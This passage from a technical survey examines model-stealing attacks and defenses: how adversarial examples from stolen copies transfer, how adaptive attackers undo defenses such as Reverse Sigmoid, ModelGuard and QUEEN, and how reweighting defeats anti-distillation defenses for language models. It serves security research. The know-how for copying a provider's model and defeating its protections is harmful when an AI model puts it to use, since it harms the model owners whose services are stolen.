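Transfer is the share of the altered inputs fooling the substitute that also fool the victim. To compute it, start with test inputs that both models label correctly, and let *A* be the set of those whose altered version *x*′ᵢ gets a wrong label from the substitute. With *f* for the victim and *y*ᵢ for the true label,

Transfer = (1/|*A*|) Σ **1**[*f*(*x*′ᵢ) ≠ *y*ᵢ], summed over the inputs in *A*.

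Published scores often use a different denominator. Papernot and colleagues define transferability as the share of all altered images that the victim misclassifies, and separately report the share that fool the substitute as the "success rate". *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) also divides by all altered images. *DeepSteal* (2021), an attack that steals weights from memory, instead reports the share of altered images that the victim still classifies correctly, so a lower number means a better attack.

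Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 dog photographs that both models had labelled correctly. The altered versions fool the copy on 600, and the victim is wrong on 420 of those and on 20 of the other 400. The transfer rate is 420/600, or 70%. For the same attack, the share of all altered images that fool the victim is 44%, and the victim's accuracy is 56%. The first two figures are nearly equal when almost every altered image fools the copy, as in Papernot and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments, where the success rate against the copy was above 98.98% at ε = 0.3.

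Suppose the test also includes 100 photographs that the victim mislabelled before they were altered, and the alteration doesn't change its answers on them. The victim is then fooled on 540 of the 1,100 altered images (49%) if "fooled" means a wrong label, but on 440 (40%) if it means a changed label. Restricting the test to inputs that both models got right removes the ambiguity, because a changed label is then always a wrong one.

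An attacker may also need a particular wrong answer, such as "yield" for a stop sign. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives that answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

### Settings that move the score

In *PRADA*, which introduced the detector of that name, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) show how much the method of altering images matters. They copied digit classifiers with Papernot and colleagues' attack, using 102,400 queries, then altered images in four ways, changing no pixel by more than 64/255. Iterative FGSM takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. The momentum version also carries over the direction of earlier steps.

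| How the attacker alters the image | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| FGSM | 24.4% | 8.3% |
| Iterative FGSM | 57.4% | 12.2% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 40.6% | 17.0% |

The theft is the same in every row. A researcher who tested the undefended copy with iterative FGSM and the defended copy with plain FGSM could therefore report a 33-point drop for a defense that did nothing. The best method also depends on the goal, since momentum helped targeted attacks but hurt untargeted ones.

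The size of the allowed change, ε, matters at least as much. With one of Papernot and colleagues' digit copies, 22.35% of the altered images fooled the victim at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. With another copy, trained on queries that took larger steps, the rates were 10.82% and 82.07%. The first copy's rate was about twice the second's at the smaller ε but only about three percentage points higher at the larger one. A defense test with a large ε can therefore miss damage to the copy.

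Oliynyk and colleagues compared the settings of 12 papers that report transfer and found that the maximum change to an input ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. They warn that such choices may affect the score more than the stealing method does, and conclude that nobody can use the published scores to compare attacks.

The transfer rate also varies with the substitute's architecture. Wang et al. (2021), in *Black-Box Dissector*, attacked a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with a maximum change of 8/255. They made the copies with a theft method called ActiveThief. Adversarial examples built on a ResNet-34 copy fooled the victim 57.44% of the time, compared with 16.49% for those built on a copy that used VGG-16, an older design. Papernot and colleagues had described the effect of architecture as limited, although the transfer rates for their own digit copies ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%.

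### Examples that would have transferred without a theft

Models trained separately for the same task tend to share weaknesses. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes adversarial examples that transfer between models with different architectures or training sets. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the share that transfers can range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the dataset. An attacker with enough labelled dog photographs could train a breed classifier without ever querying the victim, and some of the adversarial images made using that classifier would still fool the victim.

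A transfer score of 75% is therefore hard to interpret without a control. The researcher needs a second model with the copy's architecture and training inputs but with labels from another source. After building examples on both models with the same algorithm and the same ε, the researcher can subtract:

Excess transfer = transfer from the copy − transfer from the independent model.

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of defenses against adversarial examples, has the right pair of attacks to compare. The attacker trains a model on the original labels in the "pure" attack and replaces them with the victim's answers in the "adaptive" attack.

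Suppose images built on an independent dog classifier fool the victim 45% of the time. Images built on a copy fool it 75% of the time without a defense and 50% with one. The defense removes 25 of the 30 percentage points that the attacker gained by stealing, which is nearly all of the gain. If images built on the independent classifier fooled the victim only 10% of the time, the same defense would remove 25 of 65 points and leave most of the gain.

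The raw score still matters to the victim's owner, whose service gets half of the altered images wrong in either case. The control also sets a floor on the attacker's success rate, because an attacker who could train the independent model would use it and get 45% even if a stronger defense cut transfer from the copy to 20%. If a defense changes the victim's answers, the researcher should also run the control against the defended service, because the independent model's examples may transfer at a different rate there.

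Copying passes on some weaknesses that separate training doesn't. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, used this to identify stolen models. They trained 18 copies on the victim's labels and 18 reference models on the true labels, then searched for altered images that fool the copies but not the references. Each image's score is *s*(1 − *r*), where *s* is the share of copies that give the chosen wrong label and *r* is the share of reference models that do. An image that works on 90% of the copies and 80% of the references scores 0.18, while one that works on 90% and 10% scores 0.81. They kept images scoring at least 0.95, and on CIFAR-10 these separated copies from independent models perfectly in the main tests. The method failed on copies that the thief had trained to resist adversarial examples. Because they searched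 for images specific to copies, their result doesn't measure how much the transfer in an ordinary attack exceeds what a separately trained model would give.

Some published transfer rates seem to be weak evidence that the copy learned much about the victim. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, Juuti and colleagues trained copies on only five labelled images per class. The copies' agreement with the victim, measured as an F-score averaged over the classes so that rare signs count equally, was about 18%, yet untargeted adversarial examples made from them fooled the victim 91% of the time. Copies that poor have learned little about the victim, so the likelier explanation is that changes of 64/255 easily fool a traffic-sign classifier. A control experiment would have settled whether this is correct.

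### Copies that are poor imitations and good tools

Adversarial examples built on an exact copy of a model also fool the original. When Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks almost weight for weight, every adversarial example they built on the recovered networks transferred. Most stolen models are much cruder, and they can score well on one success metric but poorly on another.

Papernot and colleagues concluded that a substitute's accuracy does not correlate strongly with how well its adversarial examples transfer to the victim. They based this on three traffic-sign copies, the least accurate of which (60.12%, against 71.42% for the other two) produced examples that transferred as well as the others' or better. In their digit experiments, however, the correlation between accuracy and transfer is about 0.88 across the nine architectures they tabulate, and it stays above 0.8 without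 the copy that shared the victim's architecture. The digit results suggest that more accurate copies usually produce examples that transfer better, with exceptions.

Juuti and colleagues found a large exception on the traffic signs. All three attacks below started from ten real images per class and used about 110,000 queries.

| How the attacker creates new queries | Agreement | Targeted transfer |
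|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues' method | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Gradient steps toward randomly chosen classes | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Random color changes | 62.5% | 27.5% |

The copy trained on color changes imitates the victim best, but it is the least useful for making adversarial examples that fool the victim. Color changes probably teach a copy to cope with the varied lighting of road photographs, while gradient steps lead toward the boundaries that an adversarial example has to cross. A defense that forced an attacker from the third copy's 62.5% agreement down to the first copy's 16.9% would look very successful if judged by agreement, even if it left the attacker better able to fool the service.

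These experiments used small networks and date from 2016 to 2018. Liang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, tested commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Face++. The image task was to recognize emotions in photographs of faces. The team sent the services up to 80% of each dataset, trained copies on the answers and kept the rest for testing.

Their score for altered images, "adversarial fidelity", is the share of adversarial examples on which the copy and the victim give the same label. The printed definition is unclear about which model the examples target, but the gradient method they name would have to use the copy, since the victim services are closed. Adversarial fidelity differs from transfer. If an altered face makes the copy answer "angry" and the victim "sad", and both are wrong, the example transfers but lowers adversarial fidelity.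 An example that fools neither model raises adversarial fidelity even though the attack has failed.

In one test, Liang and colleagues used semi-supervised learning, which saves queries by training the copy on the victim's answers together with extra images that the copy labels for itself. Against Amazon's service, with 2,048 queries on the FER+ dataset, this raised ordinary agreement from 59.66% to 62.32% but lowered adversarial fidelity from 18.59% to 15.7%. The same pattern appeared at all three smaller budgets, though at 512 queries the drop in fidelity was less than half a point, well within the variation between runs. Liang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the method blends training images and so smooths out the sharp bends in the victim's decision boundary.

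Adding adversarial examples to the queries tended to lower agreement and raise adversarial fidelity. Against Face++ on one dataset, one version lowered agreement from 47.91% to 45.48% and raised adversarial fidelity from 15.54% to 17.29%. Adversarial fidelity improved in 17 of the 24 comparisons in Liang and colleagues' table, although they call the improvement consistent across all cases. The effects are small, and every score is low. Amazon's service has eight emotion classes, so two models answering at random would agree on 12.5% of inputs. The study is decent evidence that a method can improve one score while lowering the other, but weak evidence about how dangerous these copies were.

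### Defenses judged by transfer

Returning only hard labels is the simplest defense for which both agreement and transfer have been measured. Using 50 real images per class and no artificial ones, Juuti and colleagues found that copies trained on labels agreed with the victim almost as often as copies trained on probabilities, with a difference of zero to three points. Untargeted transfer on digits was 48% with labels and 65% with probabilities, and targeted transfer on traffic signs was 25% and 35%. Hiding the probabilities therefore barely hinders an attacker who wants to use the copy as a product, but it reduces transfer by a quarter or more. This supports Lee and colleagues' untested suggestion about attackers who train only on labels, although the comparison involved no perturbation.

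Only indirect evidence supports the opposite case, in which a defense makes the copy too inaccurate to replace the victim but the copy's adversarial examples still transfer. The digit copy (67% accurate) and the traffic-sign copy (16.9%) were poor because their training data were poor, and neither victim had a defense. They show that an inaccurate copy can still produce adversarial examples that transfer. Copies trained on a defense's misleading answers may behave differently, because those answers could also corrupt the copy's gradients.

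Defense papers could easily test whether adversarial examples made on the copy also fool the victim, but the scores they usually choose don't measure this. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested Adaptive Misinformation against Papernot and colleagues' attack by measuring the copy's accuracy, and noted that the attack produced less accurate copies than Knockoff Nets. An attack built to find decision boundaries will look weak when judged by accuracy. *MISLEADER* (2025), a defense that replaces the deployed model with one meant to be harder to copy, counts a theft as successful if the copy closely mimics the victim on the attacker's own query distribution, which needn't include altered images. Liang and colleagues had a measure of adversarial fidelity, but when they tried rounding confidence scores into a few intervals as a defense, they reported only its effect on ordinary agreement, which fell by an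 average of 1.68 points on Amazon's service.

A transfer score can also be low because the victim is robust, even if the copy is good. Papernot and colleagues trained one victim on adversarial examples with ε = 0.3, which makes a model harder to fool with such changes. Images altered by that amount fooled the copy 93.55% of the time and the victim 1.31%. These figures don't show whether the training made the copy any worse. Someone who measured only transfer would rate the training as a nearly perfect defense against model stealing, even though a rival might still obtain an accurate digit classifier.

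When the victim's training was weaker, at ε = 0.15, adversarial examples at ε = 0.3 fooled it 10.12% of the time if they were built directly on the victim and 38.54% if they were built on the copy. The training had made the victim's own gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the underlying weakness, so a direct attack alone would have understated how vulnerable the victim was.

Adaptive Misinformation raises a different problem. Altered images may lower the victim's confidence enough to make the defense return a wrong label, so some could count as transferred even though the underlying model would have labelled them correctly. Reporting the underlying model's label beside the released one would distinguish these errors from real transfers.

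An evaluation should measure transfer when the model's owner worries about evasion, as with malware filters or traffic signs, or when a defense paper claims to prevent attacks that a copy makes possible. The test should fix the alteration method, ε and the type of attack in advance, use several values of ε so that the scores don't all bunch near 0% or 100%, and include an independently trained model. A company that only fears a cheaper competitor doesn't need this score. Low transfer rules out only evasion that relies on a copy, but some attackers search for adversarial examples by querying the victim directly.

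## What the attacker knows about the defense

In Lee and colleagues' test of Reverse Sigmoid, the copied digit classifier was only 68% accurate. But the defense's formula is published, and an attacker who had read it might have tried to undo the changes to the model's outputs before training the copy. The 68% figure doesn't measure how well that would have worked.

### From no suspicion to full knowledge

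Lee and colleagues used an oblivious attacker, which trained on defended outputs as if no defense existed. An adaptive attacker changes its method because it knows or suspects that the service has a defense.

Adaptive attackers differ in how much they know about the defense. Suppose the dog-breed company runs Reverse Sigmoid. An attacker may only suspect that something is wrong, perhaps because the service gives "boxer" a 20% chance on an obvious photograph of a beagle. A better-informed attacker knows that the company uses Reverse Sigmoid, but not how strongly. The best-informed attacker also knows the settings β and γ and lacks only the secret key, if there is one. The key is a random number that the company generates and can replace.

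Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have assumed that the attacker knows everything about a system except its key. A company can replace a leaked key in minutes, but it can't easily replace an algorithm that attackers have studied, and algorithms do leak. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) describe a leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The leak exposed two measures they count as defenses against copying: the service inserted fake tool definitions into the model's instructions and summarized the model's reasoning between tool calls.

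Reverse Sigmoid has no key, so an attacker who knows β and γ knows the whole defense. Adding random noise doesn't necessarily help, because an attacker can send the same query many times and average the answers. Noise works as a key only if the service derives it from a secret so that a repeated query gets the same answer.

Research on adversarial examples shows why the assumption matters. Libon and colleagues say that stronger, adaptive attackers broke defenses that had been tested only against fixed attackers, citing Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and Tramèr, Carlini and co-workers (2020). They say the same thing later happened to image alterations meant to protect artists from generative AI and to defenses against jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its rules.

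### Estimating the clean answer

An adaptive attacker against a defended classifier usually estimates the clean outputs from the defended ones before training. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) calls this step a recovery mechanism. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the average of all the clean outputs that the defense could have turned into the released output, weighted by how likely each is given the released output.

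How well an attacker can undo a defense depends on how many clean outputs lead to the same released output. In the earlier example, Reverse Sigmoid turned (0.9, 0.1, 0) into (0.56, 0.24, 0.20). No other clean output gives that result with those settings, so an attacker who knows them can recover the original exactly. If a defense released the same output for a hundred different clean outputs, the attacker could do no better than their average. An attacker may therefore be able to undo a large distortion easily but be unable to undo a small one.

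Published recovery attacks require different amounts of knowledge about the defense. For the Smoothing attack, the attacker only has to suspect that a defense exists. The attack queries the victim with several altered versions of each image and averages the answers, so the defense's perturbations partly cancel. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attacker that also identifies the defense. This attacker trains small shadow models of its own and applies known defenses to their outputs. It can then use the resulting pairs of clean and defended outputs to train one network to recognize the defense and another to reverse it.

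Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) assume in *ModelGuard* that the attacker can run the victim's defense on any clean output. Their Partial Bayes attack (pBayes) builds a table of clean outputs and their defended versions, then averages the clean outputs whose defended versions match the released answer. The full table would be too large to build, so they fill it only with outputs close to the true clean one. A real attacker doesn't know the true clean output, so pBayes is more a stress test than a simulation of a theft. They also ran D-DAE+, a version of D-DAE that learns from the same table and so has the same advantage.

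### ModelGuard

Tang and colleagues compare existing defenses with two new ones. ModelGuard-W chooses the output that should most mislead an oblivious attacker, within a limit on distortion. ModelGuard-S maps many clean outputs to the same released output.

In one test, the victim was a ResNet-50 that classified photographs from Caltech256, a dataset with 256 classes, with 85.67% accuracy. The attacker used the same architecture and 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. All the defenses in the table below except Adaptive Misinformation preserved the top label and kept the ℓ1 distance from the clean output at about 1.0 or less.

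| Defense | Copy's accuracy, oblivious attacker | Copy's accuracy, D-DAE | Copy's accuracy, pBayes | Highest agreement, any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 87.9% |
| Reverse Sigmoid | 76.9% | 80.8% | 82.8% | 87.7% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 66.2% | 80.2% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.8% | 87.9% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.0% | 51.0% | 80.8% | 85.0% |
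| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 74.3% | 75.2% | 79.1% |

Against an oblivious attacker, ModelGuard-W is clearly the best defense, and Prediction Poisoning also beats ModelGuard-S. Against pBayes, only ModelGuard-S keeps the stolen copy's accuracy more than a few points below that of a copy stolen from an undefended model. The same defenses come first when the copy is measured by agreement instead of accuracy, so the best defense here depends on what the attacker knows, not on which of these metrics is used.

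ModelGuard-S keeps a list of stored outputs for each top label. For each new query, the service returns the first stored output within the distortion limit of the clean output. If there is none, it returns the clean output and adds it to the list. If the dog classifier has stored (0.9, 0.1, 0) and its clean output for the next beagle is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the service returns (0.9, 0.1, 0) again and an attacker can't tell the two photographs apart from their outputs. The service returns the first match rather than the nearest because the nearest could change as the list grows. An attacker who repeated a query and got a different answer would then learn that the clean output lies near a boundary between two stored ones.

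Tang and colleagues also prove a limit on recovery. Let *Y* be the clean outputs for *N* queries and *C* classes, *Ŷ* the released outputs, and *Ỹ* the attacker's estimate. Then

E‖*Ỹ* − *Y*‖² ≥ (*NC*/2πe) · exp(2*h*(*Y*|*Ŷ*)/*NC*),

where *h*(*Y*|*Ŷ*) is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the clean outputs remain to someone who has seen the released ones. No method of recovery from the released outputs can beat this limit, however clever it is.

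The limit applies to the error in the recovered probabilities, though, and a copied model can be useful without accurate probabilities. It also doesn't account for what an attacker learns from the images or from further queries. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the most successful attack on ModelGuard-S was Smoothing, which sends altered images, rather than pBayes.

A defense can resist recovery and still allow theft. ModelGuard-S gave substantial protection on CUB200, a set of bird photographs, where the best copy was 55.6% accurate, compared with 71.3% without a defense, and agreement fell from 79.7% to 59.3%. On CIFAR-10, the best copy's accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 85.4%.

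### QUEEN

*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tracks how much of each class's typical range a user's queries have covered. Once coverage passes a threshold, the service starts returning answers meant to make the copy's training run backward.

When a copy trains with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to its raw scores is *h* − *c*, where *h* is the copy's current list of probabilities and *c* is the service's clean list. If the service returns 2*h* − *c* instead of *c*, the gradient becomes *h* − (2*h* − *c*) = −(*h* − *c*), which is the original gradient reversed. For example, if the copy currently gives a dog photograph probabilities of 0.6 for beagle, 0.3 for basset hound and 0.1 for a third class, and the clean answer is (0.9, 0.1, 0), the service would return (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Training on that answer would make the copy less confident that the dog is a beagle,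 but an honest customer who received it would also see basset hound as the most likely breed.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran the same recovery attacks as Tang and colleagues. These are the results on CIFAR-10 when the attacker queries with natural images:

| | No defense | ModelGuard-W | QUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy's accuracy, oblivious attacker | 87.4% | 74.9% | 10.0% |
| Copy's accuracy, D-DAE | 87.4% | 64.7% | 78.2% |
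| Copy's accuracy, D-DAE+ | 87.4% | 58.2% | 50.2% |
| Copy's accuracy, pBayes | 87.4% | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Highest agreement, any attack | 88.2% | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Victim's own accuracy | 92.7% | 92.7% | 90.0% |

Against QUEEN on CIFAR-10, an attacker unaware of the defense gets a copy no more accurate than guessing among the ten classes. An attacker using pBayes loses about three points of accuracy, and honest customers lose nearly as much. The first result alone would suggest that QUEEN nearly solves model stealing.

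Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that recovery attacks limit QUEEN, especially when the attacker can restore the correct top label, but they still conclude that it outperforms other defenses in most cases. They leave ModelGuard-S out of that comparison, saying that ModelGuard-W is usually better. ModelGuard-W is better against oblivious attackers, but Tang and colleagues designed ModelGuard-S specifically for adaptive ones. Under the most successful attack on each defense, QUEEN beats ModelGuard-W by about one point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a small margin given that QUEEN also makes the victim model less accurate.

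### What the defender assumes about the attacker

QUEEN's calculation needs *h*, the output of the attacker's copy, which the defender never sees. The defender therefore trains shadow models on parts of its own training data and uses the average output of a random selection of them in place of *h*. Chen, Zhu and colleagues say that the defender doesn't know the copy's architecture, its training settings or the attack method. But they still assume that the copy behaves much like the averaged shadow models, and that the attacker trains on the probabilities with one of two common loss functions.

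The reversal can fail if QUEEN's shadow models are a poor stand-in for the attacker's copy. For the same photograph, a copy at an early stage of training might give (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The shadow models still give (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the service returns (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The gradient is now (−0.1, 0, 0.1), which makes the copy slightly more confident that the dog is a beagle and so helps the training it was meant to sabotage.

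Adding shadow models to QUEEN hardly changes the result. Under D-DAE+, the copy's accuracy was 52.1% with one shadow model and 50.2% with ten. Averaging ten models may give a steadier estimate, but it can still estimate the wrong quantity.

Other researchers have made the assumption explicit and tested parts of it. *BODAME* (2021) derives a defense for attackers who use kernel models (a family of methods that compare new inputs with known examples) or stochastic gradient descent. In its experiments, the defender's stand-in still works when the attacker learns from new queries. This is good evidence that the stand-in tolerates different queries, but it doesn't show whether the stand-in would still work if the attacker used a different learning method. *Model Privacy* (2025) treats known and unknown attack strategies separately and looks for worst-case guarantees against the unknown ones, using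 four types of learning algorithm as examples.

Defenses for language models make a similar assumption. Papers on these defenses call the victim the teacher, the copy the student, and the defender's stand-in for the copy the proxy student. Antidistillation sampling (ADS), which Savani and co-workers introduced in 2025, changes the teacher's probabilities for each next word or word fragment to favor choices that would make the proxy student worse at a task. In the standard test, the proxy is Qwen2.5-3B and the attacker trains Llama-3.2-3B, so the defense has to work on a model it wasn't tuned for. However, both models have about 3 billion parameters, and a much larger student could respond differently.

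Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that the choice of proxy also affects honest users. When they replaced the proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family and kept the strength of ADS the same, the victim's accuracy on grade-school math problems dropped from 82% to 21%. They had to roughly halve the strength to restore the original accuracy. The attacker's model was the same in both cases, so the experiment shows that ADS has to be retuned for each proxy, but not how well it works against different attackers.

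### The Distillation Game

Allouah and colleagues treat defense as a game in which the provider moves first and the attacker responds. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) had already described attack and defense as a min-max problem. Allouah and colleagues apply this approach to language models and derive an attack that researchers can run.

For a prompt *x*, let *P*₀ be the undefended victim's distribution over possible answers *y*, and *P* the distribution that the provider releases. The attacker collects answers from *P* but needn't give them equal weight in training. Let *Q* be the distribution after the attacker has reweighted them, and let *v*(*x*, *y*) be the value of an answer for training the copy. The game is

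*V*(ε, ρ) = min over *P* of max over *Q* of E[*v*(*x*, *y*)], with *y* drawn from *Q*,

subject to KL(*P*‖*P*₀) ≤ ε and KL(*Q*‖*P*) ≤ ρ on average over prompts.

The provider's budget ε limits how much the released answers may differ from the victim model's normal ones, which protects honest users. The attacker's budget ρ limits how selectively the attacker may reweight the released answers. At ρ = 0 the attacker trains on the answers without reweighting them, as an oblivious attacker does. The attacker can't give weight to an answer that the provider would never release.

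For a fixed *P*, the attacker's best response is

*Q*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *P*(*y*|*x*) · e^(η*v*(*x*, *y*)),

where η rises with the budget ρ. Suppose three collected answers have values 2, 1 and 0. At η = 0 each gets a third of the weight. At η = 0.5 they get 51%, 31% and 19%, and at η = 2 the best one gets 87%.

The attacker estimates the value of an answer by comparing two gradients. One shows which change to the copy would make the answer more likely, and the other shows which change would reduce the copy's errors on the task the attacker cares about. An answer is valuable when the two point the same way. Answers that a defense has filled with nonsense usually score low. For example, one victim protected by ADS was asked how many airplane seats would be empty, and it repeated the question and wrote "raid" over and over.

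Allouah and colleagues tested this attacker on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH, a harder set. The victim was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They tested ADS and their own defense, Product-of-Experts (PoE), which blends the victim's next-word probabilities with those of a proxy student. They averaged the copy's accuracy over three runs.

| Test and defense | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, equal weights | Copy's accuracy, reweighted | Relative gain |
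|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | −1% |
| GSM8K, ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 50% |
| GSM8K, PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 26% |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1% |
| MATH, ADS | 61% | 9% | 13% | 50% |
| MATH, PoE | 60% | 9% | 13% | 44% |

Their headline result, which applies to ADS, is that reweighting raised the copy's accuracy by roughly 50% in relative terms on both tests. The absolute gains were about 17 points on GSM8K and between four and five on MATH.

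Reweighting helps the attacker because the defense has made some answers much worse than others. It made almost no difference in the undefended runs, so it isn't simply a better way to train a copy. On GSM8K, ADS appears to lower the copy's score by 23 points when the attacker weights all answers equally, but by only 5 when the attacker reweights them. ADS also loses its lead over PoE, although the difference between them under reweighting is small compared with the variation between runs. PoE also slows the victim less on GSM8K, by a factor of 1.64 compared with 2.93 for ADS.

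Filtering out obviously bad answers explained only a small part of the benefit of reweighting in a test by Allouah and colleagues. They discarded answers that contained unexpected scripts or repeated one token (a word or word fragment) more than eight times in a row. Under ADS, this raised the accuracy of a copy trained with equal weights on the remaining answers by 2.6 points, but a copy trained by reweighting all the answers was another 15.7 points more accurate. Libon and colleagues improved the accuracy of copies made under ADS much more by deleting only the repetitive passages and keeping the rest of each answer. This may have worked better because discarding a whole answer also discards any good reasoning in it.

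Allouah and colleagues call their estimate of what leaks to an attacker a lower bound. Their attacker sends no extra queries, doesn't choose which prompts to send and doesn't rewrite the answers. A more capable attacker could do all three and also reweight the answers, so it should do at least as well.

This argument assumes that the attacker can judge the value of an answer, which requires held-out examples of the task. The researchers set aside 2,246 GSM8K problems for this purpose. An attacker copying a model's skill at a well-known kind of math problem could easily get such data, but one copying a rare skill might not be able to, and could do worse than the reweighted results suggest. The held-out problems probably don't explain the gain by themselves, since in a separate experiment a copy trained only on GSM8K questions and final answers reached just 3.4%.

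The game also has a better defense than the two that Allouah and colleagues tested, ADS and PoE. Those two follow from the provider's best response to a fixed measure of value, which doesn't allow for the attacker's reweighting. Allouah and colleagues prove that an optimal defense against the reweighting attacker exists, but they don't build it. Their results show that ADS and PoE leak more than they seemed to, but not how much the optimal defense would leak.

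### Surviving one attack

An adaptive test can make a defense look stronger than it is if the attack is weak. Against ModelGuard-W on Caltech256, D-DAE produced a less accurate copy (51.0%) than an oblivious attacker did (56.0%). A paper that tried only D-DAE might have reported that the defense became stronger when attackers adapted, but with pBayes the copy's accuracy rose to 80.8%. The same problem appears with QUEEN on CIFAR-10, where the copy's accuracy was 50.2% with D-DAE+ and 84.2% with pBayes.

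The same attack can perform very differently across papers. With no defense on CIFAR-10, the Smoothing attack produced a copy that was 87.9% accurate in Tang and colleagues' experiments and 65.4% accurate in Chen, Zhu and colleagues'. When the copy's accuracy can vary by more than 20 points without any defense, an attack's failure against a defended service is weak evidence that the defense works. Running every attack on the undefended victim as well, as both papers do, reveals this problem.

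An attack may also adapt to the wrong part of the defense. The recovery attacks on QUEEN are designed to repair falsified answers, but an attacker could instead spread queries over several accounts to avoid triggering them. Tang and colleagues raise this weakness for defenses that monitor individual users. Chen, Zhu and colleagues reply that the provider could detect linked accounts by their internet addresses, but they don't test this. Attackers who copy language models can also paraphrase the answers or continue training the copy with reinforcement learning.

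Surviving one adaptive attack shows only that the attack failed as implemented and with the resources it had. Surviving several that target different parts of the defense is better evidence. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, but only within its assumptions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues' limit on recovery in support of QUEEN, but the inequality holds for any altered output and guarantees little unless a lot of uncertainty remains about the clean outputs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues don't show that this much uncertainty remains, and pBayes recovered enough to train a good copy.

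Defenders can object that this standard is impossible to meet. An attacker with unlimited knowledge, queries and computing power will defeat any defense in theory, because answers that are useful to customers are also useful for training a copy. Tang and colleagues' threat model comes close to assuming such an attacker, with unlimited queries, enough computing power for any recovery method and, in pBayes, a table built around the true answers. A defense that fails this test may still be useful against real thieves.

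The objection is a good reason to limit the attacker's resources, but a poor reason to assume the attacker doesn't know how the defense works. One person can work that out and tell everyone else, whereas each attacker has to pay for their own queries. Libon and colleagues suggest deriving the query limit from the defense itself. If a defended model answers correctly 75% of the time, an honest user who repeats each question until the answer is right needs about 1.33 queries per question on average. The attacker should get at least as many, because a provider can't easily forbid the number of queries it expects honest customers to make.

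The attacker's computing power is harder to settle. Libon and colleagues don't count anything the attacker does on its own machines toward the cost of the attack, because the provider can't control it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues note that recovery attacks require many shadow models, at a cost they call "non-negligible". They don't measure that cost, but they trained ten shadow models for CIFAR-10 in 94 seconds for their own defense. At that scale, the computing power required seems unlikely to stop an attacker who thinks the model is worth stealing.

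Some defenses fail even when the attacker's knowledge is strictly limited. The D-DAE attack doesn't need the victim model's clean outputs, yet it raised the accuracy of a copy made under the Prediction Poisoning defense from 66.2% to 80.2%, less than three percentage points below that of a copy stolen from an undefended model.

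## What data the attacker has

An attacker who knows every detail of a defense still needs inputs to send to the victim. How closely those inputs resemble the victim's training data affects how good a copy the attacker can train, and some defenses work only when the resemblance is poor.

### Four grades of data

In their audit, Oliynyk and colleagues grade an attacker's data by how similar it is to the victim's. For the dog company, original data could be photographs the company collected but never used, same-subject data could be dog pictures from social media, and unrelated data could be pictures of buildings. A data-free attacker trains the copy only on synthetic inputs.

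Collections of unrelated images often contain some relevant ones by accident. Some researchers remove these, while others leave them in and report the overlap. The audit counts both kinds of collection as unrelated because more than half of the images in each are unrelated. An attacker listed as having "unrelated data" may therefore have had a fair number of useful images.

Comparisons between grades of attacker data can also mislead when the query budgets differ. *Attackers Can Do Better*, by Oliynyk and colleagues, discusses an earlier paper on attacking CIFAR-10 that concluded random real images are enough. The copied model in that paper was 94% accurate after 3.4 million queries with unrelated images, and 90% accurate after 269,000 queries with images of the right subjects.

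Oliynyk and colleagues compared three grades of attacker data at equal query budgets. The victim was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, which had 93.6% accuracy and returned only labels. The same-subject images came from CINIC-10, and an image generator produced the synthetic ones. One copy used SimpleNet, a small network trained from scratch, and the other used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

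| Attacker's images | 1,000 queries, from scratch | 1,000 queries, pre-trained | 45,000 queries, from scratch | 45,000 queries, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (original) | 50.4% | 82.3% | 90.5% | 95.3% |
| CINIC-10 (same subject) | 41.3% | 71.3% | 84.4% | 89.4% |
| Synthetic | 24.4% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 77.1% |

The grades rank in the same order in every column. The pre-trained copy did better with 1,000 original images than with 45,000 synthetic ones, and it needed 45,000 CINIC-10 images to match the 89.1% it reached with 5,000 original images. The middle row may overstate how well the same-subject attacker does, because CINIC-10 is partly made up of CIFAR-10 images.

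Oliynyk and colleagues attribute the gap between the lower two rows to how difficult the images are. They argue that an attacker does better with images harder than the victim's own than with easier ones, and that CINIC-10 is harder and the synthetic set easier. But CINIC-10 also differs from the synthetic set in containing real images, so the comparison is weak evidence that difficulty causes the gap.

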